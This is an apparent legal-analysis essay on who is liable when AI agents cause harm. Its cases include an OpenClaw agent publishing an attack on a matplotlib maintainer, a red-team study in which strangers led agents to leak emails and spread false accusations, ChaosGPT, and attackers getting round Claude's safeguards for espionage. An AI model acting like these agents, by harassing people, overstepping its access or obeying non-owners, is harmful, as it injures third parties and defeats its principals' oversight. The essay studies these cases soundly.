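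The user chose the goal and gave the assistant live access, but could not alter the model or repair the booking system. The developer, Anthropic, could have changed the model's behaviour for everyone. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outsider's system during one of Anthropic's tests in January, but Anthropic only discovered this in August. A court would have to decide whether Anthropic should have checked its records sooner. OpenClaw's makers get the smallest share of liability because they gave the program away and did not control the model. Installing the program securely takes some technical skill, according to the Australian research centre ADM+S, so clear warnings and safe default settings would count in the makers' favour.

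*Product Liability for AI Systems* (2026) discusses how Australia's product liability rules apply to AI. The member could not use these rules to avoid proving carelessness, because they cover injury and certain damage to property, and the member lost only money. A claim against the gym might be simpler, because Australian consumer law requires businesses to provide services with due care and skill.

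For a careless financial loss, Victoria limits each defendant's liability to its own share. But the court generally ignores the blame of anyone who is not part of the case. If the member sued only the user and the seller, the user would owe

$$\text{A\$}1{,}000 \times \frac{300}{300 + 400} \approx \text{A\$}429,$$

and the seller the remaining A$571. Either could try to reduce its bill by bringing Anthropic or OpenClaw's makers into the case, though the legal costs would soon exceed the sum in dispute. In New South Wales a court may take the absent parties' blame into account, so the same member might recover only A$700.

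## An AI agent that attacked a software maintainer in public

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. Its task, fixing bugs in scientific software, was harmless. The case against the person who deployed it rests on the personality they gave it and on how little they supervised it.

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. An account called MJ Rathbun, described on its website as an AI agent, submitted a small change meant to make the code run faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the case, that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

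The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog, according to Willison. In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy and of keeping AI agents out of open-source software. It attributed his motives to "insecurity, plain and simple" (Cyber Magazine, 2026). The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

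### How the deployer ran the agent

The deployer came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Their account is unverified, but Shambaugh quotes it at length. They described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They said they told the agent to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also to schedule its own work and blog often, including about its dealings on GitHub, the site where developers share code.

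The deployer's messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long. When it reported that somebody had commented on its code, they typically answered, "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the bad reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". They did not explain why they kept it running for another six days. One sentence of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The denials on either side suggest that they left out a "not", but a claimant's lawyer would certainly question them about the wording.

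Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. According to Shambaugh, GitHub's records show the account working day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that run. This makes it very unlikely that a person was typing throughout, but it doesn't rule out one short instruction. If Shambaugh's estimates are right, a claimant could not prove that the deployer more likely than not ordered the attack.

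### Standing instructions as evidence of fault

OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in text files and gives them to the model at every turn. MJ Rathbun's main file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out" and champion free speech. The agent was not to "stand down" when it was right, or let humans or AI bully it. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

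Such a file contains the exact words the agent received, so it can be better evidence than an employer's instructions to an employee, which are often spoken and half remembered. The words in this file do not show an intent to harm anyone, and they include advice to choose "charm over cruelty". If the file had contained an instruction to punish people who rejected the agent's code, the deployer would have intended the attack without knowing who the victim would be, much as Morris wanted his worm to enter computers he had never heard of.

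Giving an agent a combative character is a lesser fault. The deployer had sent the agent to offer code to volunteers who had not asked for it, and had told it not to back down and to write publicly about the results, so a public quarrel was easy to foresee. The rule against being an "asshole" helps show that the deployer wanted civility, but it also suggests they had considered that the agent might be abusive. Recklessness would still be hard to prove, because the instructions were fairly mild and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to make a model misbehave.

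The lack of supervision is the best evidence of negligence. It was deliberate, since the deployer told the agent to stop asking when it brought comments to them. Reading any post about a named person before it went online would have taken a few minutes.

Standing instructions are weaker evidence of what the deployer wanted when the agent can rewrite them. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation to do so, and the deployer didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh thinks a person wrote the misspelt lines, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like a model's work. A line the agent added is no evidence of the deployer's wishes, but it was careless to let an agent with a public blog change its own character without reading the changes. The file also included an instruction to report any change to the user, so a surviving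 report would show what the deployer knew.

A court would want the file's earlier versions as well as the deployer's messages. The agent published a copy of the file that matches the deployer's except for some missing lines at the end, but the deployer controlled both sources. Records from the companies that supplied the models could help, but none of the companies had a complete record. The deployer had switched between several of them, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports.

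### Who published the post, and whether it was defamatory

Defamation is the publication of a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Under US law, a person publishes a statement by communicating it to at least one other person, deliberately or through carelessness. The deployer set up the agent's accounts and told it to create a blog and post often. That makes the deployer the most obvious person to treat as the publisher, even of a post they never read, though this argument is untested.

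GitHub is an unlikely defendant, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others post on them. The model's developer is a more plausible defendant, but the precedents are discouraging for plaintiffs. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over a ChatGPT answer that falsely linked him to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. People who read an agent's blog may not have seen such a warning.

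The deployer's legal position worsened once they knew about the post. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeal court held that a jury could find a tavern's owners liable for a defamatory message about a woman on the lavatory wall, because the bartender had not promptly removed it when her husband complained. A deployer who knowingly leaves a false accusation on a blog they control has done something similar.

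Much of this post was probably not defamatory, however. Guesses about someone's motives, such as why Shambaugh rejected the code, usually count as opinion because nobody can prove them false. The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false fact, so an invented detail about his conduct might still count as defamation. Shambaugh had called the post defamatory in February, but in a 9 March interview with Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said that the untrue parts did not materially defame him. Some of the damaging parts were technically true, but would reflect badly on him only if he had rejected a person, rather than an AI agent, on those grounds.

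### The fault that a claimant must prove

Suppose instead that the agent had falsely accused Shambaugh of taking bribes to reject code. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), US states may let a private person recover damages by proving negligence, which here means carelessness about whether the statement was true. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which despite its name means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that recklessness requires the publisher to have actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth.

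| What the deployer did | Claim by a private person | Claim by a public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to make the accusation | Succeeds if they had not taken reasonable care to check it | Succeeds only if they knew or seriously suspected that it was false |
| Gave the agent a combative character | Helps to show that they should have checked its posts | Shows hostility at most, which is not enough |
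| Left the agent unsupervised | Likely to succeed, because nobody checked the accusation | Likely to fail, because they never saw the accusation and so could not doubt it |

The actual malice rule therefore favours a deployer who doesn't read what the agent writes. A public figure could reply that deliberately avoiding the truth also counts as actual malice, as the Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989). But the newspaper in that case had specific reasons to doubt its story. Telling an agent not to ask questions is weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance, unless the deployer already knew that the agent invented facts about people.

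Shambaugh would probably count as a private person. The deployer could argue that Shambaugh had joined a public debate about AI-written code, but under *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) a defendant cannot rely on publicity that the attack itself created. English law would be harder on the deployer, because the claimant need not prove carelessness and the defendant must prove that the statement was true. But the claimant must show serious harm to their reputation.

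### A deployer nobody can identify

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the deployer would require a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and another to the email provider, and that even then he might not get a name. US courts also protect anonymous speech. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required claimants to try to notify an anonymous poster and to produce evidence for their claim before learning the poster's identity, and courts in many other states apply similar tests. Such a request would be very hard for Shambaugh to win because he does not consider the post libelous.

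A claimant might argue that a deployer who says they neither wrote, ordered nor read a post has little speech of their own to protect. There may be little time to test this argument, because California and New York allow only one year to sue for defamation. Under their laws, a claim over the original post would expire in February 2027. Even if the claimant found the deployer, that person might be unable to pay damages.

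The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Unlike the attack, the article had a named publisher. The site retracted it, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh wants rules that would make AI agents identify themselves, make their owners traceable and liable, and oblige platforms to enforce both.

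Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, addresses tasks that pass through several companies' agents. She would require a verifiable identity linking each agent to its developer, and a log at every handoff recording which agent acted, what instructions it received and what it produced. That would help a court divide fault between companies. It would not have helped Shambaugh, because he already knew that MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw but did not know who was running it.

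GitHub's terms already make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for it, but they require that person to provide only a valid email address. A platform could verify the person's identity and disclose it only under a court order. This would preserve some anonymity for people with good reasons to want it, though the stored identities could leak. Shambaugh points out that no central company can impose rules on free software running an open model on somebody's own computer. An agent run this way still needs an account to post on a large platform, so checks on accounts are more promising than checks on the software.

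### When an agent obeys someone else

The person who owns an agent is not always the one who told it to act. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Agents of Chaos* with six OpenClaw agents, which ran on models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent had an owner, the study's term for the person who sets it up and controls it. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service and lasting memory, and could run commands on their own isolated machines. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used them normally and also tried to make them misbehave.

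The paper describes 11 main case studies, one of which took place after the two weeks. In nine, someone other than the owner got an agent to act, usually against the owner's interests. Agents disclosed private emails, deleted their own files and used up their owners' computing resources. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and chose which cases to report, so the count doesn't measure how often agents fail. They also describe five attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to forge an email's sender.

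In the case closest to Shambaugh's, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and gave it a made-up warning that a named man was dangerous. The agent quickly emailed the accusation to its contacts. If the man had been real, the impostor would have been the obvious defendant, and the owner would not have intended any of it. But the owner might still have been negligent. Under US law, a careless person can still be liable for a stranger's deliberate wrong if the risk of that wrong is what made the conduct careless, as when a shopkeeper leaves a loaded gun on the counter and a customer shoots someone with it.

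Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the owner, the person who made the request, the software's makers or the model's developer should be responsible. They argue that language models cannot reliably tell an owner's instructions from other text, because both reach the model in the same form. If so, an owner cannot solve the problem by writing better standing instructions, and reasonable care requires limiting what the agent can do. An agent that cannot publish or send anything without approval is much less dangerous when a stranger gives it instructions. An owner who skips such limits may also recover less compensation from the software's makers if the agent damages the owner's own files.

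Outside text may have influenced MJ Rathbun too. Its deployer said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and it could have changed its own instructions in response to what it read there. That would weaken any claim that the deployer wanted a combative agent, but not the claim that the deployer should have been watching it.

The study also makes it harder for the deployer to claim that the agent's independence was accidental. The researchers' agents rarely acted on their own initiative unless explicitly told to, and usually asked people what to do next. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this. But MJ Rathbun also asked its deployer what to do, and the deployer told it to manage its own schedule and answer people without asking first.

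## Users who give an agent a harmful goal on purpose

Most of the people in the preceding cases wanted something lawful, such as a test result, a gym class or a bug fix, and the argument is about what they should have foreseen. A user who deliberately gives an agent a criminal goal has the intent that a prosecutor would struggle to find at OpenAI, so the user is easy to hold liable if the agent does what it was told. The law is less clear when the agent fails or commits a different crime, or when the victim wants the developer to pay.

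### ChaosGPT and the law of attempt

In April 2023 an unnamed user set up a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model pursue a goal in steps, and called it ChaosGPT. The user gave it five goals: to destroy humanity, take over the world, cause chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. According to Greek Reporter, the user set it to run continuously and typed "y" at the confirmation prompt. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it ran on GPT-3.5, which was no longer OpenAI's best model at the time.

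ChaosGPT planned to search the web for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them and work them into its long-term strategy, according to Futurism. It also tried to recruit other AI agents. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reported that its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

A person who tries to commit a crime and fails can still be guilty of attempting it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the person must generally have intended to commit the crime and taken a "substantial step" towards it that strongly supports the conclusion that they had that intent. Taken literally, ChaosGPT's goals would show such intent, but the user's session appeared on YouTube, and a stunt explains the goals at least as well. A prosecutor would need other evidence that the user wanted people to die, and a web search about weapons would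 not provide it.

If the user was serious, it is generally no defence that the attempt could not have succeeded. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the attempt conviction of a man who believed he was handling illegal drugs that were in fact harmless vegetable matter. In *State v. Mitchell* (1902), a Missouri court upheld the attempt conviction of a man who fired into a bed where he wrongly thought his victim was sleeping. Both men were dangerous, because they would have committed the full crime if the facts had been as they believed.

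That reasoning is much weaker for someone whose method could never work, such as a person who sticks pins in a doll to kill a neighbour. The *Model Penal Code* lets a judge reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, if the conduct was inherently unlikely to lead to a crime and neither it nor the person is a danger to the public. Germany's criminal code lets a court reduce or waive punishment when a gross lack of understanding kept the offender from seeing that the attempt could not succeed. A ChaosGPT user in 2023 who sincerely wanted it to cause harm would have had a good claim to this leniency.

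The same user would have a weaker claim today, at least for crimes that agents can now carry out. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes a beginner who broke into 14 companies by giving two commercial coding agents vague instructions. Someone who tells such an agent to rob a bank's customers is using a method that could work, unlike sticking pins in a doll, even if the bank's defences stop the attempt.

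Using an agent can also turn preparation into an attempt sooner. In *R v Geddes* (1996), the English Court of Appeal quashed a man's conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not approached any pupil, despite evidence that he had entered a school with a knife, rope and tape. He still had most of the crime left to carry out, whereas a user who starts a continuously running agent may have nothing more to do. For crimes defined by a result, the *Model Penal Code* treats a person as having attempted the crime once they have done everything they believe necessary to cause that result. Under the Code, the user could still avoid conviction by genuinely changing their mind and stopping the agent in time.

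A user whose AI agent refuses to attack a company has not committed solicitation, because that crime requires a request to another person, and software is not a person. The same request to a human hacker would usually be solicitation even if the hacker refused. A user who runs a thousand agents has not conspired with them either, because conspiracy also requires another person. A prosecutor could argue instead that the user attempted the crime, and that the refusal is like a gun that jams. That comparison works best when the user expected the agent to carry out the attack immediately, and poorly when the user typed a request to see what would happen.

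### The 2025 espionage campaign and a prosecution in South Korea

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers tried to break into roughly 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

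People chose the targets and launched the attacks, so they intended the unauthorised access that hacking law requires. Those few decisions are enough for criminal liability, even though people typed little of the code. The obstacle is catching the attackers. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, but none has stood trial.

The human share of the work has since fallen further. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system succeeded on its own but left conspicuous traces. A person had still built or obtained the system and started it.

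Police in Seoul have made arrests over data thefts allegedly carried out with an AI agent. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that police suspect seven people of taking 8.2 million items of personal data and internal files from over 90 organisations, and of demanding 360 million won in all from 38 of them. Police referred the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, to prosecutors in October 2026. The Taiwanese report *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) calls this South Korea's first arrest over a large AI-assisted hacking operation. It says the alleged ringleader had used a coding agent since late August, along with a system that automates the simulated break-ins companies commission to test their security.

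Police allege that the group broke into about 30 organisations in the first year and another 60 in the 44 days after it adopted AI tools. That is about 16 times the earlier rate, which suggests how much the agents added. The ringleader nevertheless faces ordinary offences: breaches of the country's network law, extortion and attempted extortion. Prosecutors do not need a new crime if they can prove that he chose the victims and demanded the money.

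### Crimes committed through an innocent agent

Courts long ago developed the innocent-agent doctrine for criminals who get someone else to perform the criminal act. If that other person cannot be guilty, for example because they are a small child or have been deceived, the criminal is guilty as the principal, as if they had performed the act themselves. "Agent" here means a human go-between.

The classic case is *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby and gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, saying it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Neither the nurse nor the boy had committed a crime. The judges upheld Michael's murder conviction, although the poison had reached the baby in a way she never planned.

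An AI agent is like the nurse in that it can carry out a criminal plan but cannot be guilty of anything. If a user tells it to empty a stranger's bank account, the agent performs the act, but the user has the guilty mind and the law attributes the act to the user. *Michael* applies even if the agent chose its own route into the bank, because the user wanted the money taken and got that result.

The rule can be hard to apply to AI agents because the *Model Penal Code* refers to causing an innocent or irresponsible "person" to act, and its definition of a person excludes software. But a court can instead treat the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's shopping assistant, and hold that the user committed the crime directly. US federal law avoids the difficulty because it punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they did it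 themselves. Johnson (2026) notes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that people who meant to profit from a hack could face charges if software carried it out for them.

The innocent agent doctrine does not help a prosecutor when nobody had a guilty mind, because an innocent agent can supply the act for somebody else's crime but not the intent. Johnson quotes the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who told a Senate hearing that OpenAI's incident reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The replacement describes the conduct vividly, but it also adds employees who knew what they were doing.

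### When the agent commits a different crime

This limit matters when a user wants one crime and the agent commits another. The person behind an innocent agent must have the state of mind required for the offence that actually took place. Suppose a user tells an agent to break into a named company and copy its customer records.

| What the agent does | The user's likely position |
|---|---|
| Breaks into the wrong company | Guilty of hacking, because the user wanted a break-in and mistook only the victim |
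| Crashes the company's servers while copying | Guilty of hacking, and of a graver damage offence if the user was reckless about the damage |
| Disables a hospital on the same network, and a patient dies | Guilty of manslaughter if the user consciously took a serious risk of death |
| Blackmails an employee to get a password | Guilty of hacking or attempting it, but probably not of blackmail, which the user never intended |

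If the person who planned the hack is not liable for the AI agent's blackmail of the employee, nobody is, whereas a human accomplice who blackmailed the employee would be guilty of that crime.

Some US courts would close the gap with the rule that a person who helps with one crime is also guilty of any further crime that was its natural and probable consequence. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010 that this rule could apply to the programmers and users of AI. The user would then be guilty of blackmail if blackmail was a likely result of the plan, whether or not the user thought of it. The *Model Penal Code* rejects the rule because the rule punishes people for serious crimes when their fault amounts to negligence. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that a person who foresees an accomplice's further crime has not necessarily intended it, though the foresight is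 evidence of intent.

When users leave the choice of crime to the agent, it is fairer to hold them liable for any crime within the range they contemplated. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a member of a paramilitary group guided a car to a pub, knowing that the men in it planned an attack but not whether they would use guns or a bomb. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for helping with the bombing, because a bomb was within the range of crimes he had contemplated. A user who tells an agent to get the records "by any means, legal or not", after watching it propose threats, has accepted threats in much the same way, unlike a user who asked only for a quiet break-in.

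The agent's records would therefore be very important, because they may show whether it proposed the blackmail beforehand and what the user replied. As with the Melbourne gym booking, a user who learns of the extra crime and then uses the password has also made their own choice.

### When the developer answers for the user's crime

A victim often cannot recover anything from the criminal. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Even if the victims could identify such a person, he might have little money. The model's developer is easier to find and much richer.

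A victim could claim that the developer knowingly helped the user. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an antiterrorism statute that covers anyone who aids an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but did too little to remove it.

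The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had given the group the same service as everyone else and had no close connection to this attack. Knowing that some customers were terrorists did not make the companies willing participants in those customers' acts. The court took these principles from the ordinary law on aiding wrongdoing, so they are also relevant to other claims.

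An AI developer would rely on the same argument, which would probably succeed in a case like the espionage campaign. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, and the attackers had to get round its safeguards. In the ten days after it detected the attackers, the company banned their accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations as appropriate.

A victim's best reply is that Twitter only carried the terrorists' messages, whereas Claude did most of the attackers' work. That makes the assistance more substantial, but it does not show that anyone at Anthropic knew Claude was giving it. The developer's position would change if it identified an account as belonging to criminals and left it running for the fees. The Supreme Court also did not rule out liability where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something exceptionally dangerous. It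 cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug wholesaler was convicted of conspiracy after supplying a small-town doctor with far more morphine than his practice could need.

A deployer who markets an agent for crime would face much greater legal risk. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable for their users' copyright infringement because they had promoted that use. Texas's new AI statute also makes liability depend on intent. A security-testing agent like the one in the South Korean case has an obvious lawful market, but its maker would still be wise to check that customers own the systems they test. An advertisement promising not to check would be useful evidence against the maker.

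Negligence does not require knowledge of a particular crime, so general warnings count for more. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that developers can no longer say they did not know agents could hack outsiders, because it has happened several times. He was discussing whether developers act knowingly when their agents act unasked. That argument strains the meaning of knowledge in criminal law, but it is hard to dispute that developers should foresee such hacking, and this applies equally to deliberate misuse. Since Anthropic's report of November 2025, every large developer has had reason to expect that criminals will try to use its agents.

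The developer's traditional defence is that a user's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), petrol leaked from a derailed tank car into a street, where a man struck a match and caused an explosion. Witnesses disagreed about whether he was lighting a cigar or starting a fire on purpose. The Kentucky court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, because it could not have been expected to foresee a malicious act.

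Modern US courts are less willing to draw the line there, and would not excuse the shopkeeper who left a loaded gun on the counter. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, makes a similar comparison in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), saying that an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. Deliberate misuse is like a stranger opening that unlocked cage. If the lock is there to keep such strangers out, the owner can hardly use the stranger as an excuse.

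Safeguards against criminal use are meant to prevent users' crimes, so the better view is that a user's crime should not automatically protect a developer with careless safeguards from liability. The victim must still prove that the safeguards were careless, and a determined attacker's success does not prove this. Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers exploit are also crucial for defence. English courts are more cautious about liability for failing to stop other people's crimes, and many victims would again face the rules against recovering purely financial loss.

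If a victim does win, how the court divides the loss can matter more than the size of the developer's share. Suppose a hacker causes a loss of $1 million, and a jury puts 90 per cent of the responsibility on the hacker and 10 per cent on the developer. If each owes only its own share and nobody can find the hacker, the victim receives $100,000. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends that a defendant whose fault was failing to protect the victim from that specific crime also owe the criminal's share. The developer would then owe the whole $1 million and could try to recover $900,000 from the hacker.

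### How ordinary people assign blame

In the United States, juries decide many of these questions, and jurors' intuitions about causation may differ from the legal rules. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested such intuitions in five online studies, which recruited 689 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party.

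The second study varied how much the system decided for itself.

| What the user did | Causation: user / AI | Blame: user / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told it to get money by breaking into accounts at the bank | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 |
| Told it to "generate money quickly" | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 |
| Mentioned wanting money for a political campaign, without asking it to do anything | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 |

The espionage campaign most resembles the first row, because people chose the crime and the targets while the AI system worked out how to break in. A defendant in such a case would probably get little sympathy by saying that the AI did most of the work. The result fits an observation by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, cited in the paper, that people tend to pick out free and deliberate human acts as causes. But part of the effect may come from the wording, since only the first version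 introduced Brown as "a malicious user".

The second row is harder for courts to deal with because participants blamed the AI system most, and it cannot be a defendant or pay damages. A judge would have to tell jurors to divide responsibility among only the people and companies, and the ratings do not show how jurors would do that. Participants scored each party separately, so the scores are not shares of a total.

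The fourth study added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors, and Brown ordered the hack. Participants blamed Brown significantly more than the developer, but did not rate him as significantly more of a cause, and they thought the developer was better able to foresee the outcome. So participants did not treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, at least for a developer who had ignored a clear warning. The study did not include a developer who had taken reasonable care.

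In the other version, the developer had skipped the tests and Brown had asked only for money, then left the system unsupervised. Participants rated the developer about as much of a cause as the AI system, and rated Brown as less of a cause than when the story did not mention the developer. A user in this position would therefore have good reason to bring the developer into the lawsuit.

The way lawyers describe the technology could also affect how much blame a user gets. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, the split lowered his average blame for the same request from about 50 to 28, but it made no significant difference when he had ordered the hack. A defence lawyer could therefore help a careless user by describing each component in detail, but this would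 probably do little for a user who ordered the crime.

Real jurors hear both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case before they decide, and any of these could change the pattern. The studies also used a single story in which the facts were certain. None of them included a user whose agent committed a different crime from the one ordered, so they don't show how a jury would treat a hacker whose agent turned to blackmail.

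## New laws and official guidance on harm done by AI

Most of the rules that decide the preceding cases predate AI agents. California, Texas and the European Union have since passed laws on harm done by AI, and members of the US Congress have proposed bills. Official bodies in Britain and Singapore have published guidance on how existing law applies. The laws, bills and guidance differ on who should be liable and how much fault a victim must prove.

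| Instrument | Who can be liable | Fault required | Harm covered | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California, in force) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Depends on the claim | Depends on the claim | No exemption |
| Responsible AI Governance Act (Texas, in force) | Developers and deployers | Intent | Listed abuses, such as encouraging crime | No penalty over a system not yet deployed |
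| Product Liability Directive (EU, for new products) | Makers, importers and sometimes sellers | None, but the product must be defective | Injury, and damage to private property or data | Leaves out products not yet on the market or in commercial use |
| UK legal statement (guidance) | Anyone who owed the victim a duty of care | Usually negligence | Mainly injury and damage to property | Ordinary rules |
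| Singapore paper (discussion) | Anyone in the supply chain | Negligence, with strict liability as an option | Any civil loss | Not discussed |
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Mainly developers | Negligence, or none if the product is unreasonably dangerous | Injury, property, money, reputation and distress | No special rule |

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The ban covers a laboratory testing its own model, a programmer who alters someone else's model and a person who asks an AI assistant to book a class.

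Few defendants had tried this argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, found no defendant who had won with it. It cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.

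Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about what an AI system had done. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in its letter *Request for Signature* (2025) that the Senate then added a list of arguments defendants may still make, which ended the opposition.

Suppose a Californian tells an AI agent to get a seat on a full flight, and the agent cancels a stranger's ticket. If the stranger sues, the user can still dispute causation, for example by showing that the airline had already cancelled the ticket by mistake. The user can also argue that a reasonable person would not have foreseen an agent interfering with other passengers' bookings. The user can blame others too, such as a developer who had seen the agent do this in tests, or an airline whose website let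 anyone cancel anyone's ticket.

California has banned defendants from arguing that an AI agent acted on its own, but they may still make the similar argument that nobody could have expected it to act as it did. The difference matters when the defendant had been warned. A developer whose tests had shown the agent cancelling strangers' tickets might once have argued that the agent, rather than the company, made the choice. The law now bars this argument, and the developer cannot call the behaviour unforeseeable because its own tests had revealed it.

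Under AB 316, the plaintiff still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim. The Children's Advocacy Institute compares the rule to a lawsuit over a dog bite, in which a negligent owner cannot blame the dog, but AB 316 does not go as far as California's dog-bite law, which holds owners liable even when they were careful. The ban on blaming the AI applies only to civil cases, so a person charged with hacking could still argue that they never intended their agent's break-in.

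### Texas and the requirement of intent

The Texas Legislature took a much narrower approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which came into force on the same day as AB 316. The Texas law forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves or somebody else, or to commit a crime. It also bans AI systems built with the intent to discriminate against protected groups, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. Texas left out the duty of care that Colorado had adopted, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* points out. A developer who was careless, or who knowingly took a serious risk, has therefore not broken the Texas law.

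The ban on encouraging crime also fits chatbots better than agents. A chatbot can encourage a user to attack someone, but an agent that breaks into a server by itself is not encouraging anyone. The agent's developer would therefore probably be outside this ban, even if they had wanted the break-in. Ordinary computer-crime law would apply instead.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. A company normally has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and the penalty for a violation it cannot fix is between $80,000 and $200,000. The money goes to the state, so a victim who wants compensation has to bring an ordinary tort claim, which the Act neither helps nor prevents.

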